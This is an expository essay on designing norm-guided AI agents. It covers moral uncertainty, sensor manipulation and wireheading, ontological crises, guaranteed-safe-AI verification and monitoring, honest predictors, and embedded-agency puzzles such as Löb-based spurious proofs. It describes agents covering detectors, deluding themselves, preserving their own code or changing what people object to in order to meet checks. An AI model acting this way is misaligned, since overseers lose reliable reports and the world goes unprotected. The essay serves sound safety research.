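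One reply is to use a rule that needs no exchange rate. Gustafsson and Torpman (2014), in *In defence of my favourite theory*, recommended the favourite-theory rule largely for this reason. Eight years later, Gustafsson rejected it because of a case in which it does worse according to every theory the agent takes seriously. The agent starts with a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories. It is about to read a new argument that will raise one of them to 0.6, but it does not know which. What it can do afterwards depends on the news:

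| News | Option | Value under theory 1 | Value under theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours theory 1 | Bold | 5 | 1 |
| Favours theory 1 | Safe | 4 | 4 |
| Favours theory 2 | Bold | 1 | 5 |
| Favours theory 2 | Safe | 4 | 4 |

The new favourite recommends the bold option whichever way the news goes. If theory 1 is true, the news favours it with a probability of 0.6, so always taking the bold option has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always taking the safe option has a value of 4. The figures for theory 2 are the same. The agent therefore knows in advance that its rule has a lower expected value than playing safe, whichever theory is true. The argument doesn't depend on comparing the two theories' units, so a defender of the rule can't answer it by rejecting such comparisons.

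The link between the news and the available options looks contrived, but Gustafsson also constructs a longer case without it. Bargaining separately at each choice does only slightly better here. With worst outcomes as the disagreement values, the agent takes the bold option 60 per cent of the time, which gives an expected value of 3.64. It could raise the expected value to 4 by bargaining over whole plans before the news arrives, but it would have to stick to the plan afterwards.

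Another reply is to put the theories on an artificial common scale. The agent could score the best option under each code 0 and the worst 1, so that lower is better. Moving right then has an expected score of 0.4 and staying has 0.6, so the car moves right. With only two options, this method always picks the same one as the favourite-theory rule when the codes disagree, and Gustafsson's case counts against it too.

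The designer of a norm-guided agent can also compare two traffic codes by using a norm they share to put their weights on a common scale. This option is less open to someone torn between utilitarianism and Kant, since traffic codes have many norms in common. Suppose both codes forbid driving through a red light, with a weight of 5 in code A and 50 in code B. If the offence is equally serious under both, ten units of code B are worth one unit of code A. Moving right then has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, compared with 0.6 for staying, so the car moves right. Gustafsson mentions a similar proposal by Tarsney, which combines theories as far as their content allows a comparison and otherwise follows the most plausible group.

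The yardstick is still an assumption, since the second country might really take all traffic offences more seriously. Choosing a different norm as the yardstick could also change the exchange rate. But the designer can write the assumption down and ask lawyers from both countries about it before the car crosses the border.

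## Making the norms refer to the world itself

The car's norm forbids it from moving right when a cyclist is there, not when the camera reports one. This wording matters because an agent can often change what its sensors report more easily than the world itself.

Suppose a robot looks after a workshop where a fire has just started. Its world model records whether there is smoke in the room (*s*), whether a cover is over the smoke detector (*k*), and whether the detector's warning light is on (*w*). By a law in the model, *w* is true exactly when *s* is true and *k* is false. The robot can put out the fire, which takes four steps and clears the smoke, or cover the detector, which takes one step. The designer could write the norm as F*w*, "the warning light must not be on", or as F*s*, "there must not be smoke". Both versions apply to the state at the end of the plan.

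| Plan | Smoke | Cover | Warning light | Steps | F*w* (reading) | F*s* (world) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Yes | No | On | 0 | Violated | Violated |
| Cover the detector | Yes | Yes | Off | 1 | Met | Violated |
| Put out the fire | No | No | Off | 4 | Met | Met |

A robot that takes the shortest plan without violations will cover the detector under F*w* and put out the fire under F*s*. The fault under F*w* is only in the norm, because the world model is the same in both cases and correctly predicts that covering the detector leaves the smoke in the room.

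The designer could keep F*w* and add a norm against covering the detector, but the robot could then unplug it or blow the smoke away from it with a fan. F*s* rules out all these tricks because none of them puts out the fire. But the designer has to include *s* in the model, and the robot has to infer *s* from the warning light because it can't perceive *s* directly.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this problem in a general form. They give an agent a delusion box, which is any mechanism that lets it rewrite its own observations. If the environment sends the observation *o*ₑ and the agent takes action *a*, the agent receives

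*o* = *d*(*a*, *o*ₑ)

where *d* is a program that the agent chooses as part of its action. At first *d* passes every observation on unchanged.

They compare four idealised agents that have no limits on computation and differ only in what they maximise and how they weight the future.

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it keep using the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward that arrives with its observations | Yes, it sets the reward to the maximum |
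| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined by its observations | Yes, it shows itself the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Yes, it shows itself something easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | No, because its own program can teach it little |

The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't have to be sure that the box exists to use it. Suppose it assigns a probability *P* to the box existing and expects an average reward of *m* without it, where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least *P*, and not using it is worth at most *Pm* + (1 − *P*). The agent therefore uses the box if *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *m*), which is two thirds if *m* is 0.5.

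The robot with the norm F*w* is like the goal-seeking agent because its norm depends only on a reading. An agent that deludes itself may still be harmful. Ring and Orseau argue that, under simplified conditions, an ideal reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box acts exactly like an agent whose only task is to preserve its own code, since it would stop receiving perfect rewards if its code were replaced.

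### Utility defined on a learned model

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes a remedy in which the agent first infers a model of its environment from everything it has done and observed. The agent then computes utility from the states of that model instead of from its observations.

Let *h* be the history of actions and observations so far, and let *q* be a program that might describe the environment. The agent picks as its model *q*₀ the program with the highest value of

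*P*(*h* | *q*) × 2^−|*q*|

where *P*(*h* | *q*) is the probability that *q* would produce those observations in response to those actions, and |*q*| is the program's length. The formula favours short programs that fit the history. The utility of a history is then

*u*(*h*) = Σ *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*₀) × *u*₀(*h*, *z*), summed over every *z*

where each *z* is one way the hidden states of the model could have developed, and *u*₀ is the utility that the designer gives to that development.

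In Hibbard's main example, the environment has three yes-or-no variables. Two of them copy earlier values, and the third follows a fixed rule 99 per cent of the time. The agent sees two of the variables and gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the one it can't see. It can also overwrite its observations. With real observations, it can work out the hidden variable from what it saw one step earlier, but if it overwrites them, it can only extrapolate from the last real ones. The chance that the rule has held for 100 steps in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, so its guesses gradually become no better than chance. Hibbard proves that an agent with the correct model will leave its observations alone.

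The reason, which is fairly general, is that the agent gains utility by knowing the state of the world and needs its sensors for that. But the argument fails in a fully predictable environment, where an agent with a complete model can calculate what will happen without using its sensors. Hibbard also demonstrates the approach only with examples and does not prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

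The approach also needs an accurate model. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts this but points out that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than self-delusion. For example, a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

### From utilities to norms

A designer can apply the same definition to norms by setting *u*₀ to the negative of the total weight of the norms violated in *z*. The agent then minimises the total weight of the violations it expects in the world as its model describes it. Hibbard (2015) similarly argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that a utility function can express the preferences behind a set of rules and settle conflicts between them.

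The agent also still has an incentive to keep its sensors working, at least when it has a choice that depends on them. Suppose the workshop robot must sound the alarm if there is smoke (weight 10) and must not sound it if there is none (weight 1). The chance of smoke on a given day is 0.1, and the detector is always correct.

| Detector | Policy | Expected violation |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Sound the alarm when the light is on | 0 |
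| Covered | Never sound the alarm | 0.1 × 10 = 1 |
| Covered | Always sound the alarm | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |

Covering the detector therefore costs the robot at least 0.9, without any norm about detectors.

A good model also describes the sensors, so a norm can refer to something in the robot's model and still go wrong, as F*w* does. The designer has to make sure that the norm refers to the smoke and not to the light. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates the inner state of the world from the agent's self-delusion. An agent whose utility depends only on the inner state has no incentive to delude itself, but some other utility functions directly reward delusion.

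The problem returns when a norm refers to the agent's beliefs. A robot that must sound the alarm "if you believe there is smoke" can comply by covering the detector, so that it never forms the belief. Like the car with the blind spot, it needs a separate duty to look.

People can also serve as sensors. If the norm is "nobody may object to the outcome", an agent could comply by changing what people object to. Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* discusses the same problem for an agent that maximises human satisfaction. It proposes judging future outcomes by the values people had when the agent learned its model, so that the agent gains nothing by changing people's values later. The drawback is that the agent ignores any genuine change of mind until somebody updates the model.

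### Carrying a norm into a better model

Norms about the world depend on the terms of a particular model, and the agent may replace that model. Suppose a car's first model uses the term "pedestrian" for any upright, moving object of roughly human size. A better model might have separate terms for bodies, wheelchairs, clothing and shop dummies on trolleys, but no "pedestrian" term. The norm "do not hit pedestrians" would then refer to nothing in the new model.

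de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, an ontology being the set of things and states that a model distinguishes. His example is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it no longer has a definition of its goal. A norm about readings would avoid this because the sensors stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects that solution because designers care about the world outside, and an agent may manipulate the readings.

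He proposes translating between the models by comparing how they behave. Each model has a finite number of states, a table *T*ˣ with the probabilities of moving between states after action *x*, and a table *A* with the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The program looks for a translation *φ* from the new states to the old ones and another, *φ*⁻¹, back again. Both can be partly random. A good pair should satisfy two requirements:

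- Translating a new state into the old model, taking a step there and translating the result back should give the same prediction as the new model. The same should hold in the other direction.
- A state and its translation should lead to the same sensor readings.

The program measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, it minimises

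Σₓ [*D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ *φ*⁻¹*T*₀ˣ*φ*) + *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ *φT*₁ˣ*φ*⁻¹)] + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀*φ*) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁*φ*⁻¹)

This follows de Blanc's description, but his printed formula has an extra translation in each of the last two terms, which doesn't fit the sizes of the tables.

He tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can only tell whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The last column of the table adds a norm that is not in his example, a ban on standing in the third of the four old cells.

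| New cell | Old cell it translates to | Utility | Violation of the added norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | About 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

After the change, the agent's goal is still to be at the right-hand end, but the ban can now be violated by degrees instead of only fully or not at all. An agent that minimises total violation can work with a half violation, but a filter that discards every plan with a violation needs a rule for what counts as a violation.

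De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. It works only when both models have finitely many states and share the same sensors and actions. The search found several different solutions, and he reports the best of ten runs. A deeper limitation is that the method matches the models only by their behaviour and sensor readings. If people and shop dummies looked and moved alike in the old model, the translation cannot recover which of them the norm was supposed to protect.

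Hibbard instead handles changing models by having the designer describe what the utility function is about in words, pictures or recordings. The agent matches that description to something in the model it has learned, and matches it again when the model changes. The description preserves information that the old model never contained, such as photographs of real people. The method depends on the program that does the matching, and if nothing in the model fits, the agent either fails or keeps searching.

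### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make a model of the world central to a general proposal for AI safety. Their design has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable and so plays the part of the norms
- a verifier, which produces a proof or another quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

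The system itself can be a neural network that nobody understands, provided that its outputs pass the verifier.

They need the world model for the same reason the workshop robot does. Without one, a verifier can check only how a program's outputs depend on its inputs, such as "whenever the detector reports smoke, the program sends the alarm signal". To check that nobody breathes smoke, it needs a model of how smoke spreads and what people do when they hear an alarm.

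In the strictest case, the verifier proves a statement of this form:

every course of events that the world model allows, with this system running, meets the specification

The proof applies to the real world only under two conditions that it does not establish. The world model must allow everything relevant that could really happen, and the specification must rule out what people actually want to avoid.

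However, the world model can be vague without being wrong. Suppose it states only that a cyclist rides at up to 8 metres per second, in any direction. Within two seconds the cyclist could be anywhere up to 16 metres away. If the verifier proves that the car avoids that whole area, the car cannot hit the cyclist during those two seconds, whatever the cyclist does. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this method for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can model both accurately and readably. But a car that must allow for every possible movement may be unable to drive down a busy street. The proof also fails if a cyclist rides faster than the model allows, for example at 12 metres per second on an electric bicycle.

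If the world model might be wrong, the guarantee gets weaker in a predictable way. With a probability of error of at most *ε* per step, a system that provably meets its specification for *n* steps will meet it in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. Even if *ε* is one in 100,000, the guarantee for an hour is only about 70 per cent. The true figure may be much higher than the proof shows, since many errors in a model cause no accident.

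Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the system while it runs. If observations contradict the world model, a simpler backup system takes over and brings the car to a safe state. They also suggest writing the specifications in logic and using neural networks to recognise what terms such as "person" refer to. This would link the norms to the world, but the guarantee would then also depend on the networks.

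### Whether anyone can model an open environment

Critics doubt that world models good enough for such proofs exist outside controlled settings. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, a system would struggle to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions. *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that the proposal only moves the problem, since somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. It recommends putting the effort into asking directly what could go wrong.

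Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this kind of objection and give three replies. First, the world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model leads to a weak guarantee rather than a false one. Second, an AI system could carry out a complicated and dangerous plan only if it could predict the world well, so if such systems are possible, accurate world models are too. Third, every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

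The first reply works if the designers know roughly how uncertain they are, but a gap they do not know about, such as a model with no cyclists in it, does not show up as uncertainty. The second reply is weaker than it looks because a dangerous AI system needs to predict only the results of its chosen plan, while a guarantee has to cover everything that might happen. The system's model also does not have to be readable by people. The third reply is correct and is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but the fact that other methods share the problem does not show that this one can provide a guarantee in an open environment.

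They also say that the best current theories of physics are completely accurate in certain domains, so a proof could in principle start from those theories. They admit that the computation would be immense. A car also couldn't work out where a cyclist behind a parked van is from the laws of physics alone.

The objection matters less in narrower settings. Engineers already build models by hand for aircraft controllers, where the operating environment is known or controllable. Dalrymple and colleagues list modest early uses, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

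### Why ARIA changed its programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has run a programme on this idea since 2024. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

In November 2025 the agency cancelled the part of the programme that would have funded specialised machine learning. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading AI model of the past year had exceeded his expectations. He expected general models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway, and thought the agency would more likely than not have selected no team.

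The second version of the programme's thesis followed in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports that the agency moved the £18 million for machine learning into tools for writing and checking mathematical models, specifications and proofs. She adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient instead.

Its first application is cybersecurity. An earlier American programme had shown that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks, including on a crewed helicopter, but writing the proofs took too much work for large systems. Ammann expects AI to make that work manageable. Later applications are to include energy, transport, medical devices and scientific models. For scientific models, the aim may have to shift from proving a model correct to checking that it is consistent.

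Neither of the stated reasons is that open environments turned out to be impossible to model. Still, the new starting point fits the critics' argument, because software, unlike cyclists, follows rules that people wrote down. The programme also hasn't given up on richer models, and one of its aims is a common mathematical language for combining different kinds, including discrete, continuous and probabilistic ones. Ammann acknowledges that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check.

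### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

An agent can also get its forecasts from a separate system, but this helps only if that system has no incentive to distort them. For example, a forecaster with the goal of getting the car to move right could report that the road was clear even if it wasn't.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that developers can train a system to forecast without giving it a reason to prefer one outcome over another. In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero, the organisation behind the proposal, compares such a system to the laws of physics, since gravity pulls an apple down the same way no matter who is sleeping under the tree.

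Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* contains an early version of the idea. Its first-stage agent only computes and reports the most probable model of a history that is already complete. The report can't change that history, so the agent can do no better than to report accurately. Other, simpler agents have to perform the actions it learns from.

Bengio and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a system that learns from text. A program first converts the text into statements, keeping "a newspaper reported that the bridge was closed" separate from "the bridge was closed". The system has observed the newspaper's report, and it treats the bridge's closure as a hypothesis that may explain the report. The warning light and the smoke are related in the same way. Separating reports from what they describe should let the system learn from human writing without adopting the writers' claims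 or goals.

The predictor then learns to estimate the probability of a statement *y* in a context *x*, given a prior and a fixed set of data. Training must be consequence-invariant, which means developers never reward, rank or select a predictor for the effects of its answers. They also may not choose between two versions by how well each did after release. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, but training doesn't favour any of those effects.

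Separate code decides whether to release an answer, using the predictor to estimate the risk. It compares the log-odds of harm, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), with and without the answer, and withholds the answer if the difference exceeds a threshold. For example, if releasing an answer raises the probability of harm from 0.0001 to 0.001, the difference is about 2.3, so the code would withhold the answer if the threshold were 1.

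The safety argument concerns the chance that training accidentally produces a dangerous predictor, one that would cause a particular serious harm despite this check. Bengio and colleagues prove that

*P*(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

Suppose all possible predictors are grouped by their training error. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when the predictors are random. *C* is the largest factor by which training can increase the share within a group. For illustration, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that the trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

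The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of training error, because causing the harm would take many coordinated underestimates of risk, or very large ones.
- Training does not happen to favour them strongly, so *C* stays small.
- Developers keep to consequence-invariant training.
- Nobody has engineered the prior or the data to steer the forecasts.

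The inequality is easy to accept, so the argument depends on whether *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are but don't measure them. One objection is that training might produce a hidden goal-seeking process inside the predictor, even though nobody rewarded it. They reply that such a process would have to bias many safety-related answers in a coordinated way, and that predictors with this pattern are rare whatever causes it. They admit that the predictor might hold beliefs it can't express in statements. Commercial pressure is another weak point, since a company that keeps the versions its customers like best is selecting by consequences.

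The argument also doesn't cover unintentional errors. This is a large gap for the car, because a single wrong forecast that the road is clear could injure a cyclist. Bengio and colleagues argue separately that the forecasts become accurate with enough data and computation, but no real system has unlimited amounts of either. The proof also doesn't cover misuse, hostile queries or agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, reports that critics doubt the approach would be so solid in practice or arrive in time to matter.

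If such a predictor works, it would suit a norm-guided agent well, because the agent could use it to estimate how likely each action is to injure a cyclist and then apply its own norms and selection rule. The predictor would not supply the norms. Bengio and colleagues treat a sentence such as "torture is wrong" as something people say, and do not promise that the predictor would converge on moral truth.

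A difficulty remains even with a perfectly honest predictor, because announcing a forecast can change what happens. Suppose a traffic service announces a probability *p* of a jam on a bridge, some drivers stay away, and the real probability becomes 0.9 − 0.8*p*. Announcing 90 per cent would make the real probability 18 per cent. The two match only if the service announces 50 per cent, since 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5.

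Sometimes any of several forecasts would be accurate if announced. For example, a 5 per cent forecast of a bank run could keep customers calm, while a 95 per cent forecast could send them to withdraw their money. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of forecast to the separate code, which must follow written criteria that outsiders can audit. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) also places the problem in that code rather than in the predictor, and proposes reporting a set of forecasts instead of a single one. A norm-guided agent could treat the two announcements as possible actions. With a norm against causing bank runs, it would announce 5 per cent.

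## Reasoning about an agent that is part of its own model

When an agent's world model includes the agent itself, its own choice is one of the facts the model describes. This can make it hard to compare actions. Suppose a car is choosing between moving right and staying in place. It has to derive what would follow from each, although it will do only one of them. Suppose also that the model contains the car's control program, and it follows from the model that the car will stay. "If the car moves right, it will hit a cyclist" then has a false condition, which makes the conditional true in propositional logic. "If the car moves right, nobody will be hurt" is true for the same reason. The car can prove both, so neither helps it choose.

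Conditional probabilities have the same problem. The probability of a collision given that the car moves right is the probability that both happen divided by the probability that the car moves right. If the car is certain to stay, both of those probabilities are zero, so the conditional probability is undefined.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call an agent embedded if it is part of the environment it reasons about. They contrast it with somebody playing a video game, who sees only the screen, acts only through the controller and never has to think about himself. Most theories of rational choice, including AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, describe an agent like the player. AIXI considers every environment that is computable in a broad sense, but it is not itself computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI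 therefore does not consider environments that contain a second AIXI agent, and that the theorems about its performance do not apply in them.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant write this as two short programs, slightly reworded here:

```
Agent:
  search for proofs of sentences of the form
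    "if Agent = 5 then World = x, and if Agent = 10 then World = y"
  if some proof has x > y, return 5
  otherwise return 10

World:
  if Agent = 10, return 10
  if Agent = 5, return 5
```

The possible values of *x* and *y* are 0, 5 and 10. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can code programs and proofs as numbers, so arithmetic can express statements about both, including the agent's own program.

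An agent can take five or ten, and it receives exactly what it takes. It takes ten unless it can prove that five pays more. If it searches for long enough, it finds such a proof and takes five, even though ten would have paid more.

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □*P* mean "arithmetic proves *P*", and let ⊢ mean that arithmetic proves what follows. Löb's theorem is:

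if ⊢ □*P* → *P*, then ⊢ *P*

By Löb's theorem, if arithmetic can prove □*P* → *P* (if *P* is provable, then *P* is true), then it can prove *P*. This is surprising because anyone who trusts arithmetic accepts □*P* → *P* for every *P*, but arithmetic can prove it only for sentences that it can prove anyway. If *P* is a contradiction, the theorem implies that arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. As Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI safety*, this is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

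The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if *L* is provable, then *P*". Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists.

1. *L* ↔ (□*L* → *P*), by the choice of *L*.
2. □*L* → □(□*L* → *P*), from line 1.
3. □*L* → (□□*L* → □*P*), from line 2, because if a conditional and its condition are provable, so is its conclusion.
4. □*L* → □□*L*, because arithmetic can check any proof that exists.
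5. □*L* → □*P*, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □*L* → *P*, from line 5 and the assumption □*P* → *P*.
7. *L*, from lines 1 and 6.
8. □*L*, because lines 1 to 7 prove *L*.
9. *P*, from lines 6 and 8.

For the agent, let *P* be "if the agent takes five, it gets 5, and if the agent takes ten, it gets 0".

1. Suppose that *P* is provable.
2. The agent then finds a proof that five pays more, so it takes five.
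3. The world returns 5, so the first half of *P* is true.
4. The agent does not take ten, so the second half is true because its condition is false.
5. So *P* is true if it is provable, which is □*P* → *P*.
6. Arithmetic can prove line 5 from the code of the two programs, so by Löb's theorem it proves *P*.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The general error is a spurious counterfactual, a provable but misleading statement of the form "if I did this, that would follow", which is true only because the agent does not do it. The agent can't discover the mistake by thinking longer, because *P* is true, or from experience, because it never takes ten.

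The example depends partly on how the agent is written, since finding a proof can only lead it to take five. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that searches for any proof that gives the payoffs of both bills, starting with the shortest. It takes ten, because the correct proof is very short. But if a programmer replaces the world program with an equivalent one whose output is harder to work out, the spurious proof can become the shortest.

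*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) examines an agent that searches for the payoff of each bill separately. In this case, the derivation works only if the agent knows the order of its own search, because it must prove that, if a proof of "ten pays 0" existed, it would find that proof before any other proof about ten. Knowing more about itself can therefore lead the agent to choose worse.

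### Norms and spurious proofs

Kowalski's agent rejects any action from which it can derive "false". A car could apply the same idea to its own program by moving right for an ambulance unless there is a proof that moving right injures a cyclist. Suppose there are no cyclists on the road, and let *P* be "if the car moves right, it injures a cyclist". If *P* is provable, the car doesn't move right, so *P* is true because its "if" clause is false. By Löb's theorem, *P* is therefore provable, so the car stays where it is and the ambulance has to wait.

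This also makes the car's explanation of its choice misleading, because its log would contain a valid proof that moving right would have injured a cyclist, even though the road was empty. An agent that counts violations can go wrong in the same way, by proving that staying violates one norm and moving right violates two.

Requiring a proof that the chosen action complies is safer. If the car stays only after proving "if I stay, every norm is met", then staying makes the condition true, so the norms are met as long as arithmetic proves only truths and the world model is right. The car may still miss a better action, but it can't violate a norm through a false condition.

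A designer who wants the agent to trust its own reasoning might add the norm "if the agent can prove that an act is permitted, then it is permitted". Applied to hitting a cyclist, this norm has the form □*P* → *P*, where *P* is "hitting the cyclist is permitted". By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that hitting the cyclist, or any other act, is permitted. Alpay and Alakkad (2025), in *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency*, treat self-endorsing policies of this kind as a hazard. The designer can avoid it by limiting the norm to proofs that do not use the norm itself.

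An agent that takes an action whenever it has a proof that it will do so is just as vulnerable, because this rule again meets the condition for Löb's theorem. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that an adversary could use this to lead the agent to take an arbitrary action.

### The chicken rule and searching for the best outcome first

Spurious proofs depend on the agent proving that it will not take some action. Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule to prevent this, called the chicken rule after the phrase "playing chicken with the universe". Before doing anything else, the agent searches for proofs that it does not take some action *a*. If it finds one, it immediately takes *a*.

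If arithmetic proved that the agent does not take ten, the agent would take ten, and arithmetic would have proved something false. If arithmetic proves only truths, no such proof exists. So the agent never acts on the rule, but having the rule blocks the spurious proofs.

Benson-Tilsen objects that the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own program would keep the rule. The rule is even less attractive for an agent with norms. If an error in the car's axioms allowed a proof that it would not drive into a cyclist, the car would drive into the cyclist. And as long as the axioms are sound, nobody can use them to prove that the car never takes a particular action on its list, which is what a safety engineer would want to prove. The designer can remove from the list acts that are always forbidden, but not acts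 such as moving right, which are forbidden only in some situations.

Another repair changes the order of the search. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a form of proof-based decision theory, in which an agent chooses by proving what its actions lead to. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the actions and takes the first one that provably leads to that outcome.

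In the five-and-ten problem, the agent first looks for a proof that taking five pays 10. If it found one, it would take five and get 5, so arithmetic would have proved something false. The agent therefore finds no such proof, then looks for a proof that taking ten pays 10. That proof exists because the statement follows from the world's code, so the agent takes ten. A norm-guided agent could similarly look first for an action that provably leads to no violations, then for one that provably leads to the smallest possible violation, and so on.

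This order works much like the chicken rule. If the agent could prove that it would not take some action, it could also prove that this action leads to the best outcome, so it would have a reason to take it. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for agents of his type, the only order that guarantees the best choice is to check every action for the best outcome first. For example, an agent that first checks whether taking ten yields 0 and whether taking five yields 5 takes five.

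The method needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether a proof exists without searching forever. Soares and Fallenstein accept this limitation because they want to define a good choice rather than write a runnable program. The method also needs a provable outcome for each good action, which an agent on a wet road does not have.

They consider it a bigger problem that the method can misjudge other programs. Suppose a supervising program uses it to find the best action for a car whose software always keeps it in place. An ambulance is behind the car and a cyclist is to its right. The car provably never moves right, so the supervisor can prove "if the car moves right, no norm is violated". It therefore recommends moving right, into the cyclist. An agent evaluating its own choice would contradict such a proof by acting on it, but the supervisor's recommendation does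 not change what the car's software does.

### Troll Bridge

In the five-and-ten problem, once the agent takes five, arithmetic proves both that if it takes ten it gets 0 and that if it takes ten it gets 10. So a designer might tell the agent to ignore any conditional if arithmetic also proves the opposite conclusion from the same condition. A counterexample based on the consistency of arithmetic shows that this rule is not enough.

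The agent takes action 1 if it can prove that action 1 pays 10, and otherwise takes action 2, which pays 5. Action 1 pays 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not. Mathematicians are confident that arithmetic is consistent, so action 1 looks better. But arithmetic proves that action 1 pays 0:

1. Suppose the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0. Then arithmetic is consistent.
2. The agent took action 1, so arithmetic proves that action 1 pays 10. Arithmetic can also prove that the agent takes action 1, by following its program.
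3. Since arithmetic is consistent and proves that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10, it cannot refute the supposition in line 1. Adding that supposition to arithmetic therefore gives a consistent theory.
4. So arithmetic with the supposition added proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, a theory that does this is inconsistent, so arithmetic refutes the supposition.

Arithmetic doesn't prove the opposite conclusion because it can't prove its own consistency, and if it were inconsistent, the agent would take action 1 and get 0. The proposed test therefore accepts "action 1 yields 0" as a real consequence. The derivation is valid, but the inference in line 2 runs backward, from the action to the proof search that caused it. Someone asking what an action would lead to normally wants to reason forward.

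Troll Bridge, a problem devised by Sam Eisenstat, has the same structure. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll blows the bridge up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as faulty logic. The agent gets 10 for crossing safely, −10 for being blown up and 0 for staying away. It crosses only if it can prove that it will get 10 by crossing.

Let *P* be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". Suppose that *P* is provable and the agent crosses. Then the agent must also have proved that it gets 10 if it crosses. Arithmetic therefore proves two different outcomes for a crossing that takes place, so arithmetic is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10. This shows that *P* is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, *P* is then provable, so the agent does not cross.

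Staying away is defensible for an agent that acts only on proofs, since it cannot prove that its own logic is consistent. Its certainty that the bridge would blow up is odder, and in a version with probabilities it leads to a clear mistake. The agent now maximises expected payoff and follows a chicken rule, which makes it take any action to which it assigns a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule, so an agent that weighs risks should cross if it thinks an explosion is unlikely.

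But suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10. Staying away then has the higher expected payoff, so only the chicken rule could make it cross, and in that case the troll would blow up the bridge. Löb's theorem applies again, so the agent becomes certain that crossing would lead to the explosion. It would still refuse to cross, and so give up 10 points, even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point.

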